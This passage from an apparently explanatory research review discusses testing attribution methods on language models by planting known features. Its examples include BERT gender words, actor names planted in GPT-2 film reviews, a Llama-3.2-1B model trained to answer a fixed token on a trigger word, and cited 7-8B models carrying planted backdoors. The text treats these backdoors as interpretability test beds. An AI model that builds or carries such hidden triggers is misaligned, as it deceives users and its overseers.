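The control is slightly imperfect because the verb can change with the pronoun, as when "She touches" becomes "They touch". If the model has to distinguish all three classes, the verb ending therefore rules one out. Yet in the paper's example of a labeled sentence, "Paul loves his dog", the verb does not count as a correct word to highlight.

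To separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning (further training on the task), the researchers varied which parts of BERT they trained. They also trained a small network with one attention layer from scratch on the same sentences, so it had no associations from earlier training.

| Model | Trained on the sentences | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, subject words only |
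|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untouched | nothing | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT | final layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT | final layer, new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT | final layer, pretrained embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT | final layer, embeddings, attention layers | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network | everything, from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Each map's score was the share of its attribution that fell on the changed words. For most methods, this share was below 25 percent when only the subject words had changed, and often higher when all gendered words had. Part of this difference arises because more words changed in the second dataset. In the seven-word sentence about the aunt, two words changed in the first dataset and three in the second, so a map that spread attribution evenly would score 29 and 43 percent.

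Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT. When all gendered words were changed, the maps were better for the two models with trained embeddings and fixed attention layers than for the model with only a new final layer. Nearly all methods did much better on the small network than on BERT. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender associations that distort the maps, and that training the embeddings reduces the distortion.

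The comparison between versions of BERT supports this explanation, because the versions share an architecture and most have similar accuracy. Training the attention layers as well gave worse maps than training only the embeddings and the final layer, which doesn't seem to fit. But the learning rate was 2,000 times as high when the embeddings were fine-tuned without the attention layers, so the embeddings may have stayed closer to their pretrained values in the fully fine-tuned model, which would agree with the explanation.

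Results from the small network are weaker evidence, since it differs from BERT in size and depth as well as in pretraining. The study didn't test whether the models relied on words like "kitchen". Replacing such a word and measuring the change in the output would show whether the word's high score reflects a real association in the model or an error of the attribution method.

### Names and trigger words in language models

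Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a current large language model. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still presented the 2021 protocol as an important source of known answers for text. It is hard to find newer tests that plant a feature in a language model and check whether attribution detects it, and the two described here use small models.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One name appeared only in positive reviews (the "good" actor) and another only in negative ones (the "bad" actor). The planted names were in about 0.3 percent of the 24,862 training reviews. The researchers then put each name into about 10,000 test reviews to measure how much the model relied on it.

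| Test reviews | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% correct | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% correct | 33% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When names appeared in 1 percent of the reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when each name appeared in only 0.1 percent of the reviews and only 80 percent of those reviews belonged to the name's class.

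The researchers then traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, and used this finding to build a new method called Head-based Token Attribution. It scores each word by multiplying the attention a head gives the word by how strongly the information that head passes on favours one label, then adding up the results over the most influential heads. Switching off these heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is evidence, independent of the attribution maps, that the heads matter.

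To test the maps, Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores of the "bad" actor with those of random names in the same reviews. Their method and LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method also left a wider gap than LIME did, and it needs one pass through the network where LIME needed 3,000. However, they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so its success on them is not surprising. The random names were also not planted in the training reviews, so a method could tell them from the actor's name because the model had seen that name more often, whether or not the name predicted the label.

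In their text experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows the average proportion of attribution on the trigger word. This proportion can be negative.

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
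|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation removes one token at a time and records how the output changes. Its perfect score mostly confirms that the training worked, because the researchers trained the model to change its answer when the trigger is missing. Shapley values also measure the effect of the other words after the trigger is removed, and those words may well affect how likely the fixed answer is, so the lower Shapley score is not necessarily an error. The methods ranked the same for both versions, but the ordinary version's scores may be low partly because the model does not always respond to the trigger.

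Other researchers have planted behaviours in larger models for different purposes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that show a planted backdoor behaviour in more than 99 percent of tests, compared with 0 percent for clean models. The paper traces the behaviour to training examples rather than to words in the prompt. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants features in 10 or 90 percent of the training data, such as an "Amen" after every sentence, and measures how robust the models are to them. Both kinds of model would also suit a test of input attribution.

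Attribution studies of language models more often use proxies for ground truth. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes highly scored inputs and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses texts in which two other language models marked the important words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to removal tests because a language model may answer from what it learned in training, whatever the prompt contains. A planted trigger avoids this problem, since the model has no other reason to give the fixed answer. The same paper also warns that synthetic texts may contain hidden patterns that a model can exploit, which is a reason not to let a language model rewrite the reviews when planting a word.

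### A planted token with a balanced control

The missing control is easy to add to text because one review can contain both an informative and an uninformative word. The beer-review experiment with articles came close to including this control. In the following design, the two words are equally common and differ only in whether they predict the label.

An experimenter could start with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews that do not contain "Tuesday" or "Thursday", then add "Tuesday" to 90 percent of the positive reviews and 10 percent of the negative ones, and "Thursday" to half of each. Each added word goes between two sentences at a random point in the review, so both sentences stay grammatical.

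| Reviews | Both words | Only "Tuesday" | Only "Thursday" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Negative | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |

Within each class, half of the reviews with "Tuesday" and half of those without it contain "Thursday". If the experimenter instead added "Thursday" mainly to reviews without "Tuesday", it would become evidence for a negative review. A tool like *UNMASK* (2026) could help find other differences between the classes before training. It uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns as rules that a program can check.

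By the earlier formulas, "Tuesday" alone allows 90 percent accuracy and carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, while "Thursday" allows 50 percent and carries none. Adding "Tuesday" should multiply an ideal classifier's odds for "positive" by 81, which raises the log odds by 4.4, while adding "Thursday" should leave the odds unchanged.

To check reliance, the experimenter makes four versions of each test review and compares the model's outputs. For a review that is otherwise 10 percent likely to be positive, an ideal classifier would give these results:

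| Version | Probability of "positive" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 1% | −4.4 |
| "Thursday" | 1% | −4.4 |
| "Tuesday" | 50% | 0 |
| Both words | 50% | 0 |

A fine-tuned model relies on "Tuesday" if adding it changes the output much more than adding "Thursday" does. If both words have a similar effect, the model may be reacting to any added weekday.

The experimenter then computes maps for the versions with both words. If the model adds up the evidence from each word, and the baseline is a review without the word, "Tuesday" should score 4.4 and "Thursday" 0. As with watermarks on real photographs, no single attribution share is correct, so a better main metric is how often "Tuesday" gets a higher absolute score than "Thursday" in the same review. This is about 50 percent for a method that can't distinguish the two words, and should be close to 100 percent for a good one.

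A third word that was never in the training reviews, such as "Wednesday", helps to explain a failure.

| If attribution mainly follows | "Tuesday" | "Thursday" | "Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | high | low | low |
| Exposure in training | high | high | low |
| Novelty | low | low | high |
| Oddness of a stray weekday | high | high | high |

A pretrained model represents weekdays similarly, so some of the effect of "Tuesday" may carry over to "Wednesday". The experimenter should therefore measure the effect of "Wednesday" on the output too. If that effect is large, a high score for "Wednesday" is correct under the faithfulness standard.

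The model may also have had slightly different associations with "Tuesday" and "Thursday" from the start. The experimenter can measure these differences by adding each word to test reviews for a model fine-tuned on clean reviews. Swapping the two words' roles in half of the training runs, with several models for each assignment, can also cancel the differences out.

The same two words can test whether a method finds a shortcut in word order. Every review contains both words, and "Tuesday" comes first in 90 percent of the positive reviews and 10 percent of the negative ones. Neither word predicts the label by itself, so to check whether the model relies on their order, experimenters have to swap the words instead of removing one.
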